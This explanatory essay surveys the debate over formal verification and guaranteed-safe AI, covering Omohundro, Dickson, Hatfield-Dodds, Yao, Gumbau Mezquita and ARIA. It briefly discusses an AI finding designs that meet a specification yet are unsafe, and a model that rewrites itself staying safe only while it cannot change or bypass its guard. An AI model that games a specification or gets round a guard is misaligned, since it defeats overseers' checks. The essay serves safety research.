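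Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replied to Dickson that critics had the argument backwards. He argued that if a system guarantees a property, there is a proof that it does, and making that proof explicit lets anyone check it without relying on an expert's word. He was not claiming that formal methods could guarantee every property someone might want.

Omohundro cited Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement that is true in every world satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. But the theorem does not supply the axioms. If a bridge's safety depends on a property of the local soil that nobody has written down, it cannot be proved from the engineers' equations.

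Omohundro also suggested starting with engineers' existing design rules, since bridges built to those rules usually stand for a long time. Another participant in the discussion objected that the rules work because the people following them want a good bridge. Someone who wanted the bridge to collapse could probably satisfy every rule and still build in a weakness. Similarly, an AI searching for designs that satisfy a specification may find ones that satisfy it but are unsafe.

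Part of the dispute arises because some of the proposed guarantees are more ambitious than others. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. For a fixed list of known sequences, the proof mostly concerns the machine and its software. They also propose an AI that verifies whether the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence is acceptably low, which requires a model of how molecules cause disease. Dickson's objection is strong against the second proposal and much weaker against the first. However, a machine that is only guaranteed not to make the listed sequences might still make a new pathogen.

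Even a narrow proof has to describe the system that is actually in use. Dickson points out that a customer can't easily tell whether the device in front of them, or the chatbot they reach over the internet, matches the one in the proof. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems.

### The missing engineering steps

Bloomfield and Rushby object that the proposal covers only three of their eight steps for engineering a safe system. The proposal's parts correspond roughly to describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying that the system meets them. It has no separate process for finding hazards or for checking that the requirements address every hazard.

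The definition requires the world model to cover every effect of the AI that is relevant to the specification. This requirement describes what a successful hazard analysis would achieve but doesn't explain how to do one. For example, Boeing's engineers could have proved that MCAS met its specification in a model where pilots always responded correctly.

ARIA has since funded some of the missing work. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will increasingly have to place their trust in the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore funds tools that help people express what they want and show them unusual cases and hidden assumptions. It also funds research on how people affected by a system could help decide which risks are acceptable. These are reasonable responses to the objection, but the tools would have to find hazards that experienced engineers miss.

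### Three reasons for relying on proofs

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) maintains a software testing tool with about a million users. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports formal verification as one method among several but doubts three common arguments for relying on it.

One idea is that researchers could prove properties directly about a large model's parameters. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large for this. Verifiers have improved since 2024, but the largest network in the 2026 verification contest was still far smaller. The objection still holds, but it does not apply to designs that check the model's outputs instead.

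Another argument is that a world model and specification make the problem manageable. Hatfield-Dodds replies that they only shift the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. The battery example supports him, since asking what happens during a long power shortage would have revealed the flaw without any proof. But once engineers have corrected the model, a proof can cover combinations of events that nobody would think to ask about, so a project could do both.

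The remaining argument is that society could use AI to write verified software instead of building generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but thinks machine learning will keep outperforming it at some tasks. He adds that people can easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. ARIA largely conceded this point when it changed its plan. Its programme now assumes that general-purpose AI will be widely available and uses it to produce verified software. This protects some systems but does not make the AI itself safe.

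### Claims that verification is impossible

Two papers go further and argue that mathematics rules out general guarantees. Yao (2025) begins *The Alignment Trap* with what he calls a paradox: developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, but teaching an AI to be safe would require examples covering all the safety rules, which they cannot list either.

Yao makes four assumptions:

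1. The AI is flexible enough to give any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs.
2. It counts as safe only if it causes no catastrophe on any possible input.
3. A higher error rate never reduces the risk.
4. As AI becomes more capable, the error rate that society will accept approaches zero.

Yao argues that safe behaviours are a vanishingly small share of possible behaviours, that checking safety takes impractically long in the worst case, and that rare disasters provide too few examples to learn from. He also argues that the safety rules contain too much information to fit in a network, and that training for ability tends to work against safety.

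The paradox fails when the safety rules are simpler than the task. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays it well. A short program can block every illegal move, even though nobody can write down everything a strong player knows.

Some of the other results also apply less to engineered systems than they seem to. A square's diagonal has zero area, so a randomly chosen point will almost certainly miss it, but anyone can pick a point on it by making the two coordinates equal. Similarly, a payment limit rules out overspending, with no need to search all possible behaviours for a safe one. Worst-case difficulty also doesn't show that a particular problem is hard. Verifying neural networks is hard in the worst case, yet the best verifiers settled every ACAS Xu problem in the 2026 contest.

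One of Yao's three ways forward is to limit AI's capability to a level where verification is feasible. The others are to accept some risk or to invent new methods. He was preparing a machine-checked version of the main theorems, which could confirm the reasoning but not that the assumptions describe real AI systems.

Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies on established theorems about computation. The best known is Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

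In the password example, a programmer can take any program *Q* and write an assistant that runs *Q* and reveals the password if *Q* ever finishes. A verifier that could judge every assistant correctly could therefore tell whether any given program eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so no such verifier can exist.

Real computers have finite memory, so a verifier could in principle check every state of a particular machine, though this might take far too long. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this, but uses another theorem to show that no procedure can certify every safety statement that is true of all finite systems. He also proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a system that rewrites itself will remain safe after its next change. He argues that having a second AI supervise the first does not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI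 would be equally hard to verify.

These results assume a verifier that never makes a mistake and gives a definite answer for every program. Engineers can drop the second requirement by letting the verifier answer "not proved" and rejecting those programs, even though some might be safe. They could likewise require an AI that rewrites itself to prove that each change is safe before making it, though it would lose some harmless improvements. Omohundro made a similar point when he replied to Dickson that engineers need to design systems whose safety they can verify.

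Using a fixed guard also avoids having to judge the AI inside it. Moon and Varshney's proof covers any request, so it still holds if the model rewrites itself, as long as the model cannot change or bypass the guard. Gumbau Mezquita discusses several restrictions of this kind and fairly regards each as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness. His theorems rule out a universal certificate for unrestricted AI, but not a proof that a particular AI can never spend more than $100 through a particular program.

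The US standards agency NIST (2026) describes a similar argument, a proof that extends Gödel's reasoning to AI, and says the proof supports continually monitoring and updating AI systems to keep them secure.

### Expert opinion

Many experts support research on guarantees without expecting it to replace other methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design" as one research area among many. This area covers turning what a network has learned into verified code, modelling an AI's effects on the world, and building large systems from smaller verified parts. According to the report, such models of the world are still hard to build.

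More than 100 contributors from 13 countries updated the priorities after another meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They made society's resilience to AI failures and misuse a separate research area, because recent incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. ARIA had already moved in the same direction. The two changes are not fully independent, since Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark, who all co-wrote the 2024 proposal, were on the steering committee in Singapore.

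Other work focuses on the systems around AI. Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving surveyed formal-methods researchers in June 2026. That month, Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarised research into whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. In August, Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, brought experts together to discuss AI in national security and critical infrastructure. Its *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) describes formal methods as a potential source of guaranteed limits on AI systems.

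### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs have become easier to produce, which has most clearly weakened the objection that verification takes too much expert work. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple properties of software took a great deal of work, and they hoped AI would take over much of it. The proofs of 2026 show this happening for ordinary software. Keles writes that people used to ask how to prove something about a program and now ask what they can prove about it.

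The need for such proofs has also grown. Anthropic argues that standard defences against cyberattacks are no longer enough, because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs. This strengthens the case for narrow uses such as ARIA's security software, even if nobody ever builds a good model of the human body.

The software proofs leave Dickson's main objection largely unaffected. Dickson already expected AI to help with proofs, but thought it would not greatly help with modelling and specification until it was far more capable than people. The proofs don't test that prediction, because they concern processors that people designed and can describe exactly. They also don't address Bloomfield and Rushby's objection, since an AI can prove that a system meets a flawed requirement as easily as a good one.

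The impossibility theorems also still hold, because making proofs easier to produce cannot yield an algorithm that Turing showed cannot exist. However, these theorems were never the main obstacle for restricted systems.

Faster proofs do make it easier to correct a world model. When the island's engineers learn that the battery can run out, they have to add its charge to the model, change the guard and prove the result again. If that takes an afternoon instead of a year, they can do it every time they find an omission. But they still have to find the omission, preferably before it causes a failure.
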